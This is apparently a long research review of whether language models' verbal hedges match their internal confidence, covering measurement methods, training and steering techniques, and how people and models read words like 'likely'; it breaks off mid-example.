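Models are therefore only partly consistent in their use of words like "perhaps", even if we allow that they may use them differently from people. Within one kind of task, a model's hedges match fairly stable levels of confidence, but those levels are close together. The levels shift across tasks, and for most models, mainly the ranking of unhedged sentences relative to hedged ones stays the same. A user who asks a chatbot about bridges and then about a rash couldn't rely on "probably" to mean the same thing in both answers.

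Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the newest models in the study, and its figures may not apply to later models. Within model families, larger models tended to have smaller errors but didn't separate their hedges any better.

### What the instructions and the scoring add

Liu and Cohan asked each model to hedge precisely and to return only its "hedged answer". These instructions could easily lead a model to hedge every answer. GPT-5 answered one science question "Most likely, glucose", with a confidence of 0.90, and another question "It was likely Brent", with a confidence of 1.00. Without the instructions, it might have given both answers unhedged. Hedges added to satisfy the instructions would raise the markers' average confidence and bring the averages closer together, which is consistent with the low spread.

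Leaving out the instructions isn't a good solution either, because the earlier studies found that models hardly hedge without them. So the study shows more about how models hedge on request than about how they hedge unprompted. When Liu and Cohan switched to a metacognitive prompt of the *MetaFaith* type, the spread fell in all four models they tried, from 0.29 to 0.13 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. That fits the worry that such a prompt can raise the faithfulness score partly by making hedging more uniform.

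The study's list of markers also includes words that aren't hedges. For example, it counts "often" as the marker in GPT-5's sentence "Colder oceans are often more hostile to algae and cytoplankton".

Scoring whole sentences also makes the confidence scores harder to interpret. Qwen3-32B answered one question with "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", and its intrinsic confidence in the sentence was 1.00. The judge compared the new answers with the whole sentence, including the hedge, so the score may show only that those answers expressed the same doubt about Belgrade, rather than that the model consistently claimed he was born there.

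The judge's scoring can also understate a model's confidence in flat sentences. In *MetaFaith* and in Liu and Cohan's study, a new answer counts as 0 towards inconsistency if it supports a sentence, 1 if it contradicts it, and 0.5 if it doesn't bear on it. Suppose a model adds that the Forth Bridge is painted red, and none of the 20 new answers mentions the colour. Its measured confidence in the colour is 0.5, even if it would give the same colour every time it was asked. This could explain why GPT-5's flat sentences on the science questions average 0.74, while its sentences with "most likely" average 0.81. The flat ones may include more details that the other answers left out.

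### Whether repetition shows confidence

These results all rest on the assumption that a model is sure of any answer it repeats. The obvious objection is that a model could give 1883 as the date of the Forth Bridge every time, and its unhedged answer would be perfectly faithful to its confidence but wrong.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reply that such cases are "honest mistakes". On their account, a confident answer means that the model would probably answer the same way again, and an uncertain one means that it might well give a conflicting answer. They think honest mistakes call for models that know more, and that better hedging won't remove them.

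The size of this concession depends on how often models are consistently wrong. Yona and colleagues collect results on how well various confidence signals separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On realistic factual questions, most figures fall between 0.70 and 0.85. One method, which checks whether repeated answers agree in meaning, averages 0.79.

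Yona and colleagues simulate what a figure of 0.71 means in practice. If a model gets 25 percent of its answers wrong and wants to cut that to 5 percent by withholding doubtful answers, it must also withhold 52 percent of its correct ones. At 0.85, it still withholds about 28 percent of them. They use this result to make a good case for hedging doubtful answers instead of withholding them. The result also means that even if a model's hedges matched its uncertainty perfectly, it would hedge many correct answers and state some wrong ones without a hedge.

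The reply about honest mistakes leaves open whether repetition is a good sign of confidence. The game-show contestant who guessed 1760 might make the same guess every time because it is the first date that comes to mind, without being at all confident. A model asked for the birthplace of an obscure Serbian athlete could likewise fall back on Belgrade each time. If it then hedged, the measure would count the hedge as unfaithful, even though "I'm guessing" would describe its position better than an unhedged answer would.

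Consistency also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, a model should give nearly the same answer every time, so its measured confidence would be close to 1 on every question. Raising the temperature lowers measured confidence without changing what the model knows. Liu and Cohan used a temperature of 1.0 for most of their work and list its effect among the questions that need more study.

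### Looking inside the model

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by estimating confidence from the model's internal workings. Liu and colleagues tried other estimates in early work on *MetaFaith* but dropped them from the main experiments because they matched decisiveness poorly. That is an awkward reason to drop them, since the study was meant to test whether confidence matches decisiveness. If anything, the choice favoured the models, which still did badly.

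Gani and colleagues compare three estimates of confidence in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The first treats a model's confidence as high when it assigns most of the probability to a few possible next words. The second also uses word probabilities, but weights them by how the model's internal activations relate each step of the working to the one before, and carries confidence over from earlier steps. For the third, the model is given its own working up to a certain step and continues it ten times, and the estimate is based on how many continuations agree with the original step.

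These estimates disagree about how well the wording follows the model's confidence, which suggests that they don't measure the same thing. For single steps, the correlation with decisiveness is 0.45 for next-word probabilities, 0.21 for the estimate that uses activations and 0.16 for repeated sampling. Over a whole chain of working, the correlation rises to 0.63 for next-word probabilities and falls to 0.10 for repeated sampling. Hedges therefore seem to follow uncertainty moderately well if it is estimated only from next-word probabilities, but barely at all if it is estimated only from sampling.

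The higher figure may not be the more accurate one. Gani and colleagues note that next-word probabilities track the wording of the text. A model can split its probability between "opened in" and "was opened in" while assigning a high probability to one year. Many continuations may be plausible after "maybe", so a hedge could itself spread out the probabilities that the researchers compare it with. Some of the agreement might then come from the measure itself.

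Their clearest result comes from comparing an ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B with one that other researchers had trained on two million examples of written reasoning. On graduate-level questions, decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58 because the trained model's working was full of hesitation and self-correction. Confidence rose slightly by the activation-based estimate, from 0.91 to 0.93, and fell only from 0.91 to 0.82 by next-word probabilities. Llama 3.1 changed in much the same way. Training therefore made the models sound far less sure without lowering their measured confidence much, as one would expect if hedges are phrases that a model picks up from its training text. However, the finding concerns the working, and a "maybe" halfway through a calculation needn't qualify the final answer.

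Prompts of the *MetaFaith* type improved these reasoning models' accuracy but left their average faithfulness scores about the same. The scores mostly lay between 0.64 and 0.78, which Gani and colleagues call moderate. Their version of the score covers only the range of confidence that a model uses, so uniform wording can score even higher than in the table above. If confidence stayed between 0.6 and 0.9 at every step, a model that always sounded 75 percent sure would score at least 0.85.

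Ziwei Ji and colleagues (2025) treat verbal uncertainty as a direction in a model's activations. Their steering method pushes the activations along such a direction, and Liu and Cohan cite it as a way to improve faithfulness. If researchers can make a model hedge more this way, hedging has an internal cause that they can locate. They would need a further experiment to show that the model's uncertainty about a date normally acts on the same cause.

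## Whether training can make hedges faithful

Even with prompting, most models' hedges remain only loosely connected to their intrinsic confidence. Developers can also train models to hedge. The first attempts trained models to express doubt where they were likely to be wrong. Later attempts trained them to express doubt where they were unsure, which requires different data.

### Matching words to the truth

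In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) tested small-talk chatbots and found that the chatbots' expressions of doubt were a poor guide to their mistakes. The researchers could still predict accurately whether an answer was correct. They used such predictions to train a chatbot whose wording they could control, and its expressed confidence then matched its accuracy much better.

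In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer, such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence". The stated levels were well calibrated, and they stayed moderately calibrated when the questions differed from those in training.

A long answer contains many claims, and a reader may care about only one of them. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines calibration by the probabilities readers assign after reading an answer. Suppose someone reads a chatbot's paragraph on Scottish bridges and later gives a probability to each year the Forth Bridge might have opened. The chatbot is calibrated for that reader if, over many such questions, the reader's probabilities match how often the possibilities they rate turn out to be correct.

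Researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two stages to make its hedges more faithful. First, they sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had another model summarise them, with statements of confidence that reflected how many paragraphs made each claim. They trained Llama to write like these summaries. Second, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for its outputs and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earn more. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a reader gave to the correct answer.

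This reward favours honest wording. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the chance that the bridge opened in 1890 is 70 percent. Using natural logarithms, an answer that leaves the reader 70 percent sure of 1890 earns −0.61 on average, compared with −0.93 if the reader is left 95 percent sure and −0.69 if the reader is left 50 percent sure. During training, a program that imitated readers supplied the probabilities. In later tests, people's forecasts were also much better calibrated than when they read answers from a model trained only to be correct, and at least about as accurate. The readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the result is better evidence of how well people can infer confidence from a text than of how they combine it with their own knowledge.

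All three methods need an answer key, whereas faithful calibration, the target that Yona and colleagues proposed, needs only the model's own answers. If a model always gives the same wrong date for the Forth Bridge, 1883, training for accuracy should teach it to doubt or change the date, while training for faithfulness should teach it to state the date without hedging. Band's method also depends on how readers interpret hedges. If readers took "probably" to mean 95 percent, the model would have to find a weaker word for a 70 percent chance, even if "probably" matched its own confidence.

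### Putting hedges into the training answers

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method from Eikema and colleagues, trains a model on its own answers with hedges added. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured the confidence of each answer by how many of the other nine contradicted it. Then they looked up a phrase for that level of confidence and had another model work it into the sentence. In a version that took less computation, they added the phrase at the end as a separate sentence, such as "It is likely."

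Suppose six of ten answers date the Forth Bridge to 1883, three to 1889 and one to 1890. Four of the other nine answers contradict each 1883 answer, so its confidence is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56, and its hedge is "likely". Each 1889 answer gets 0.22 and "unlikely", and the 1890 answer gets 0 and "impossible". All ten go into the training data with their hedges, so the model should keep giving each year about as often as before. The table shows the phrases and how often one trained model, OLMo2 13B, used them on 932 new PopQA questions.

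| Confidence | Phrase | Share of answers after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.1 | impossible | 33.9% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | almost impossible | 20.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | unlikely | 3.0% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | somewhat doubtful | 15.9% |
| 0.4 to 0.55 | possible | 7.2% |
| 0.55 to 0.7 | likely | 6.4% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | quite likely | 3.0% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | very likely | 7.5% |
| 0.9 to 1 | certain | 1.8% |

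Training raised the binned faithfulness score on PopQA from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79 for the three models tested. OLMo2 13B did almost as well on two other sets of factual questions. The version of training that needs fewer resources helped less, with scores of 0.59–0.73. A model that described every answer as equally likely to be right or wrong would score 0.75, so these scores alone are weak evidence of faithful hedging. However, the table shows that the trained model varied its hedges.

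The method also left the content of the answers largely unchanged. Eikema and colleagues grouped sampled answers by meaning and found that training had barely changed how often the model gave each one. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points compared with the untrained model under an ordinary prompt. The drop looks larger compared with the untrained model when it was prompted to hedge. On one set of questions, the untrained model reached 48.0 percent accuracy with that prompt, and the trained model reached 41.4 percent.

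A bigger problem is that in more than half of its answers, the trained model called the answer it gave "impossible" or "almost impossible", the phrases at the top of the table. Someone who says "It is impossible that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890" is denying the date, not hedging it. In the example above, the denial would also be wrong, since the one answer called "impossible" was correct. A model whose answers are scattered over many years has no good evidence for any of them, which is different from having evidence against each. "I don't know, but my guess is 1890" would describe its position much better. The faithfulness score can't distinguish the two wordings, because it treats both as conveying a low probability.

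### Rewarding accurate confidence scores

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train numbers first and add the words afterwards. The model learns to follow every sentence with a confidence score from 0 to 1, so an answer might read "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890", with a score of 0.90. For an answer of N sentences, the faithfulness reward is

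r = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (c − g)²]

where c is the score that the model gives a sentence and g is its intrinsic confidence in that sentence, estimated from repeated answers. If g is 0.60, a score of 0.90 earns 0.91 and a score of 0.60 earns the full 1. The model also earns rewards for correct answers, for scores that match accuracy and for keeping to the format, but faithfulness has twelve times the weight of correctness.

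The model writes 32 answers to each question, and training strengthens those that earn more than the group's average. Liu and colleagues add a further step. They ask the model how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that the confidence it expressed matches its true internal confidence. They compare this prediction, P, with T, the share of sentences whose scores really do lie within 0.10 of the measured confidence:

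Z = 1 − (P − T)²

Z is 1 when the model judges its own faithfulness perfectly. Let f be an answer's faithfulness reward after weighting and o the sum of its other weighted rewards, and let f̄ and ō be the group's averages. How strongly training favours the answer is then

A = (o − ō) + (f − f̄) × (1 + Z) if f is above f̄

A = (o − ō) + (f − f̄) otherwise

Suppose an answer's scores are perfectly faithful and the group's average faithfulness reward is 0.92. With the weight of 12, the answer is 0.96 above average. If the model predicted 0.9, Z is 0.99 and the 0.96 becomes 1.91. If it predicted 0.2, Z is 0.36 and the 0.96 becomes 1.31. The idea is that learning to predict how well it reports its confidence will also teach the model to report it better.

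In the second stage, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, turns the scores into hedges. It receives the answer, a list of hedges suited to each sentence's score, and a description of the desired style, then rewrites the sentences with hedges from the list. A developer can change the style without repeating the compute-intensive first stage.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, which cover obscure facts, science exams, mathematics, hallucination detection and language understanding. They used a revised faithfulness score that covers only the range of confidence a model actually has. These are the averages for two of the models:

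| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Qwen3 8B, faithfulness | Qwen3 8B, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Reinforcement learning without the extra weight | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| With the extra weight, scores only | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
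| With the extra weight, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

After training, both small models scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.70 with a *MetaFaith*-style prompt, and GPT-5, which scored 0.61. Liu and colleagues say that the extra weight improves on ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63 percent. That figure comes from Qwen3 8B, which performed slightly worse after ordinary reinforcement learning than with no training. For Llama, the improvement was 9 percent.

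A model that always sounded 50 percent sure would also score at least 0.75 on this measure, so the trained models' lead is smaller than it looks. Liu and colleagues' breakdown of the PopQA results is better evidence. It shows that training worked about equally well at every level of confidence, while a model that always sounded 50 percent sure would succeed only in the middle of the range.

Liu and colleagues used only PopQA questions for the reinforcement learning, but they had first taught each model the format with examples from all ten tasks, with the measured confidence filled in. Without this preparation, Llama still scored around 0.8, but Qwen's scores on the ten datasets average only 0.69. Qwen's success on mathematics and science therefore depends a good deal on having seen examples of them, so the claim that the method generalises from a single dataset needs qualifying.

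A model can also become more faithful by changing its answers. If it starts giving the same year every time, a score of 1 becomes faithful. Something like this seems to have happened, because the gap between intrinsic confidence and accuracy shrank in both models, and in Qwen it shrank a lot while accuracy hardly changed. This may well be an improvement, since the reward included accuracy, but it differs from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which tries to keep the answers the same and change only their wording.

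### Steering a model towards doubt

Steering alters a model's internal activity while it is answering and leaves its weights unchanged. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction in that activity that governs how doubtful an answer sounds. They collected the questions that a model had answered with the most and the least expressed doubt, averaged the activity at the last word of the questions in each set, and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction r for each layer of the model. Steering then replaces the activity h with

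h + α × r

where α sets the strength of the push. Positive values made answers sound more doubtful and negative values made them sound less so, in all three models they tried. A direction that they found with one set of questions also worked on two others.

To make the hedges match the model's uncertainty, Ji and colleagues set α, the strength of the push toward doubt, separately for each question. They measure how widely the model's sampled answers differ in meaning and subtract how doubtful the answers sound. α is the difference, or zero if the difference is negative, so the method can add doubt to an overconfident answer but never removes a needless hedge.

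Their main result is that the share of confident false answers fell by about 30 percent. However, a model can avoid a confident false answer by hedging it or by refusing to answer. The published rates allow a rough separation of the two, in percentages of all questions:

| Model | Confident false answers before | After | Fall from giving fewer false answers | Fall from hedging false answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
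| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 | 29.1 | 11.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 | 23.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

For the smaller Llama and Mistral, about two thirds of the improvement came from giving fewer false answers. Correct answers fell by only one or two percentage points, but refusals rose sharply, from 7.8 to 21.2 percent for Mistral. The direction evidently mixes "I think" with "I don't know", which is unsurprising, since Ji and colleagues count both as expressions of doubt.

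The choice of direction mattered much less on TriviaQA than on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. When the researchers pushed Llama 3.1 8B in random directions, confident false answers on TriviaQA fell from 23.3 to 20.1 percent, compared with 19.0 percent for the doubt direction. On NQ-Open, they fell from 40.2 to 35.2 percent for random directions and to 26.2 percent for the doubt direction.

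Before steering, the correlation between how much Llama's answers varied and how doubtful they sounded averaged 0.34, and on PopQA it was only 0.05. Some of that mismatch comes from questions the model always declines, where it sounds doubtful although its answers all agree. Even so, Llama's uncertainty seems to have had only a weak influence on its wording. Steering adds this influence from outside, by measuring the uncertainty and adjusting the model's activity to match.

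### Fixed phrases and competing targets

Liu and colleagues criticise Faithful Uncertainty Tuning because its fixed phrases make the text repetitive. People who compared the two methods' answers preferred the rewritten hedges at least 95 percent of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability. Eikema and colleagues found that the choice of phrases made little difference to the score. With a second list, which ran from "highly improbable" to "definite", OLMo2 13B scored 0.80 instead of 0.78. But they also changed the examples that showed the judge how to interpret the phrases, so the test shows that a model can learn a different set of phrases, but not whether readers would understand them.

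Repetition also has an advantage, because a reader who sees the same nine phrases every day can learn how far to trust each one. That is harder when a model keeps varying its words. The preference for natural hedges doesn't show that people judged the claims more accurately. The score for the rewritten hedges also calls for some caution, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote them and judged how decisive they sounded.

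The conflict between faithful and factual calibration is harder to remove with better wording. Liu and colleagues regard it as inherent, and they include a reward for scores that match accuracy in order to soften it. Their weights show how much softening to expect. For a one-sentence answer, and leaving aside the extra weight for good self-judgement, the score c that earns the most is

c = (12g + p)/13

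where g is the model's intrinsic confidence and p is the chance that the answer is correct. For the model that always gives 1883, g is 1 and p is 0, so the best score is 0.92. The instructions describe anything above 0.90 as "very high certainty", so a user would still get a false date that sounded nearly certain. The separate reward for correct answers might teach the model the right date, but only for questions like those in its training.

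Giving accuracy more weight would lower the score for 1883, but it would also make the score a worse measure of how consistently the model gives that date. Developers have to decide what the hedge is for. A user deciding whether to print the date needs a hedge that reflects accuracy, while a researcher studying what the model has learned may prefer one that reflects the model's confidence, even when the model is wrong.

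### Whose hedge it is

Suppose the trained model answers "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890" with a score of 0.62, and Gemini rewrites this as "The Forth Bridge probably opened in 1890". The trained model supplied the date and the score, but Gemini chose "probably" using the developers' list of words and matching scores. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning also uses a list, but only to prepare the training data. After training, the model produces "likely" by itself.

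On van Elswyk's positional view, whether training can make hedges faithful depends on who is speaking. If the speaker is the first model, Gemini is like an interpreter who puts a witness's "I'm about 60 percent sure" into ordinary words. The hedge is still the witness's, and it is honest if the witness is in the position it signals. The first model must then have something like a position that its score reflects. Some evidence suggests that it does. The model gives its score without seeing its other answers, so if the score predicts how consistent they are, something inside the model must carry that information.

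That information might only concern the question. A model could learn that questions about obscure athletes get low scores and questions about famous bridges get high ones, as an outsider could after studying its record. Researchers could test this by training a second model on the same record to predict the first model's consistency. If the second model did this at least as well as the first, there would be little reason to call the first model's score a report of its own state.

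If Gemini is the speaker, it has no view of its own about the bridge and is passing on what the first model signalled. On the positional view, it can do that with "probably", because a hearer may repeat a hedged claim with the same hedge and refer challenges back to the source. "I think" is harder to justify, because Gemini would be claiming a thought that belongs to the other model, if it belongs to anything.

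On the public-signal view, it doesn't matter whose hedge it is, just as a separate machine can grade eggs as well as the machine that packs them if its grades are accurate. One weakness in comparing hedges to egg grades was that nobody had decided what a chatbot's "probably" should stand for. With the lookup list, the developers have decided, and users can hold them to it. But someone who takes this view should object to the choice of number, since the first model learned to report its own consistency and users want to know how likely the claim is to be true. Band's training suits this view better, because it rewards words that lead readers to the right level of confidence in the claim.

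## What "likely" means to a model and to its reader

A model that says "likely" only when it is 80 percent sure will still mislead a reader who takes the word to mean 65 percent. Psychologists have been asking people to put numbers on such words for more than half a century, and researchers now ask models to do the same.

### The numbers people give

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) pooled 20 studies in which students, doctors, science writers and others gave numbers for 52 expressions of probability. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, despite different questions and contexts. "Possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), some people put it near zero and others near 50 percent, so the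 average of about 37 percent falls between the two groups.

Later work has added more words and ratings. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several earlier studies with a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues. Their table covers 115 expressions with an average of 336 ratings each, and runs from "impossible" at 0 through "toss-up" at 50 to "definite" at 99.

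Averages hide how far individuals differ. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, a 2019 online survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates, gives the range that covers the middle half of the answers:

| Phrase | Median (%) | Middle half of answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| almost certain | 95 | 90–98 |
| very good chance | 80 | 75–90 |
| likely | 70 | 65–75 |
| probably | 70 | 60–75 |
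| about even | 50 | 50–50 |
| unlikely | 20 | 10–30 |
| almost no chance | 2 | 1–5 |

"Unlikely" is the vaguest phrase in the table. At least a quarter of the respondents put it at 10 percent or lower, and at least a quarter put it at 30 or higher. It is also 30 points from an even chance, while "likely" is only 20 points from it. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz also found that positive expressions were closer to 50 percent than the corresponding negative ones, except in phrases with the word "chance".

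### Where the 80 and the 65 come from

The headline of Kejriwal's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), an article for general readers, claims that chatbots use "likely" to mean 80 percent while people take it to mean 65 percent. The article itself gives these numbers only as an example of what might happen. It is based on Tang, Shen and Kejriwal's *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Llama 2 models and Baidu's ERNIE-4.0, all now old.

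Tang and colleagues put each of 17 phrases into short sentences such as "They will probably launch before us". They asked the model for the probability that "they will launch before us" and compared its answers with the University of Illinois survey. For "likely", GPT-4's median was 15 points away from people's. The human median in that survey is 70, so GPT-4's was almost certainly 85. The only alternative, 55, would put "likely" below the 60 percent that people give to "better than even". The headline's 15-point gap is therefore right for GPT-4, but both of its numbers are about five points too low.

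The gap was also larger for "likely" than for most other words. For "probable", the gap was 10 points for GPT-4 and 5 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's medians matched people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". GPT-3.5 differed detectably from people on 11 of the 17 phrases, and GPT-4 on 12.

Some of the gap may come from the sentences the models were given. The survey asked people about the words alone, whereas the models judged sentences like "The museum likely gets crowded on weekends", which is easy to believe anyway. Petridis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Catarina Belem and colleagues, which found that models give the same word a higher number when they treat the statement as true, and that this effect is much larger in models than in people. GPT-4's 85 could therefore partly reflect what it had learned about museums.

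### Newer models and bare words

Petridis and colleagues avoid this problem by giving models the expressions without the sentences. They asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions describes, and repeated each question ten times. They then compared the answers with the averages from Mosteller and Youtz.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave nearly identical probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave somewhat higher probabilities than people for the other words. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent for models and 37 percent for people. The models also differed from each other most on this word.

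The published figures allow a rough estimate for "likely". People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' averages add up to about 96, which is about 11 points higher. Models gave both words higher averages than people did, and if anything the increase was slightly larger for negative words. "Likely" can therefore account for only about five of the 11 points, which is a third of the gap for GPT-4. The two studies use different human figures, which could explain part of the difference from GPT-4's gap. The five points are also an average over models that differ widely. Two small ones, Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B, differed most from people.

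Asking for an explanation along with the number made most models' answers more consistent individually but increased the differences between models. It also caused some mistakes. GPT-5.4-nano once gave "impossible" a 90 percent chance, apparently because it had reversed the scale. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes ignored the word it was supposed to rate and instead estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

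### Chinese prompts, and "he" or "she"

Kejriwal also writes that models' estimates often shifted when the prompt changed from English to Chinese. The study supports this for some phrases. The estimate for "highly likely" moved by 10 points in both GPT models, and the estimate for "very good chance" moved by 15 points in GPT-3.5 and 10 in GPT-4. The estimate for "we doubt" moved by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4.

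Translation may well explain the shift in "we doubt". A common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect", so a sentence that uses it may suggest that the claim is true. ERNIE-4.0, which Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text, was also 40 points from the human median on this phrase, but those human answers came from a survey in English. Tang and colleagues didn't compare the models with Chinese readers, so their results can't show whether a chatbot misleads those readers.

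The claim that gender affects these estimates has weaker support. According to Kejriwal, estimates often became more rigid when a prompt changed from "he" to "she". Tang and colleagues tested this with ten sentences such as "She likely takes the bus to work" and the same sentences with "he". The pronoun made no significant difference within any model. The result closest to significance was for "probably" in GPT-4, with equal medians and a p-value of 0.07.

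The GPT models' numbers did vary less than people's with either pronoun, and for some phrases every sentence got the same number. This is to be expected, because the human figures come from 123 people and each model's come from one program with its randomness set to zero. GPT-3.5's numbers for "he" sentences also differed from its numbers for sentences without a pronoun, by 4 points for "almost no chance" and 5 for "little chance". But the difference may have nothing to do with gender, because the sentences with pronouns describe personal habits and the others describe things such as concerts and museums.

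### Reading a word and choosing one

All these figures come from models that read a word and assigned it a number. The headline about "likely" concerns what chatbots mean when they use the word themselves, which is a separate task. Someone who reads "likely" as 80 percent in another person's report might still use it for things they are only 60 percent sure of.

Reagan and colleagues asked people which numbers suited a word and which words suited a number, and the two sets of answers were highly consistent. Petridis and colleagues tested models by giving them a random number from 0 to 100, asking for a word to describe that probability, and then asking in a separate query what number the word represents. The first and last numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. A model that always answered 50 in the last step would be off by 25 on average, and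 four of the smaller models did worse. One of them, Mistral 7B, gave final numbers that were indistinguishable from chance.

The larger models are therefore fairly consistent when they turn numbers into words and words back into numbers. However, a model that turns 80 into "likely" and "likely" back into 80 gets a perfect result even if its readers understand the word differently.

### Describing someone else's forecast

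Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, studied how models choose words for another program's forecast. They simulated 100 forecasts, each a list of 100 estimated probabilities. A flood forecast might consist of numbers around 0.05, with a wider or narrower spread. Nine models had to describe how likely the event was, using one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and how certain the forecast itself was, using one of seven phrases from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers repeated this for six subjects, including floods, cancer and restaurants.

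Consistency measures how often a model picked the same phrase for an identical prompt. The calibration score compares forecasts that a model described with different phrases, and counts how often the stronger phrase went with the higher value. It is then multiplied by log(n)/log(7), where n is the number of phrases the model used. Five of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Likelihood, consistency | Likelihood, calibration | Certainty, consistency | Certainty, calibration |
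| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Picking among all seven phrases at random would score about 0.5 for calibration, so several of these models either ordered their phrases no better than chance or used very few of them. DeepSeek R1 7B is the clearest case of a consistent but miscalibrated model. It gave the same likelihood phrase nearly every time, so the reader learned almost nothing from it. GPT-5.4, by contrast, moved up the scale in clean steps, with one phrase for each level of probability, whatever the subject.

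The calibration score checks only the order of the phrases, so a model could score well while using all of them at the wrong levels. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the models' choices with ranges experts have set for such phrases. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average, with almost no bias in either direction. The other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to choose phrases that were too strong.

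Most of these models sounded too sure, which is the opposite of what the gap between 80 and 65 percent would predict. A model that took "likely" to mean 80 percent, and chose its words accordingly, would use "likely" only for higher probabilities than its readers expect, so it would sound too cautious to them. The models are mainly small, and the comparison is with experts rather than ordinary readers, but the result is a good reason not to infer how a model uses a word from how it interprets that word.

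The low scores for describing certainty are harder to interpret. The models mostly used phrases like "somewhat certain", which lowers their scores because of the multiplier. A model that used only three of the seven phrases, in perfect order, would score 0.56. The forecasts also didn't differ much in spread. Judging by the study's settings, even the widest had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so it isn't clear that "completely uncertain" fit any of them. When the researchers scored the phrases against the actual spread of the forecasts, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. Giving the models the summary statistics directly didn't help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than working out the numbers.

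### Words for the model's own uncertainty

The researchers supplied the probability in these experiments, but nobody supplies one when a chatbot says that the Forth Bridge likely opened in 1890. The chatbot's "likely" may not correspond to any single number, since Liu and Cohan found that the confidence associated with a model's hedges varies from task to task.

Duan and colleagues had models answer questions in mathematics, science and medicine using uncertainty words, then searched for the numerical value of each word that best predicts which answers are correct. If every answer contains one such word, and 90 of the 100 answers with "likely" are correct, the best value for "likely" is 0.9. The method also moves the values of words with similar meanings closer together, because some words are too rare to give a stable value. They report that models often use words like "possible" with much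 less uncertainty than people attach to them. This agrees with the higher number that models give "possible" when they read it, although a value based on correct answers measures how reliable the model is, not how sure it is.

Interpreting the models' words by the values people assign to them separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the method did worse than chance, so trusting the more confident wording would have led a reader towards the wrong answers.

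### A decision at 70 percent

Whether a gap of 15 points matters depends on what the reader is deciding. Suppose someone runs boat trips under the Forth Bridge and has to decide tonight whether tomorrow's trip will go ahead. A dry trip makes £300 and a wet one loses £700. If the chance of a dry day is p, the expected profit is

300p − 700(1 − p) = 1000p − 700

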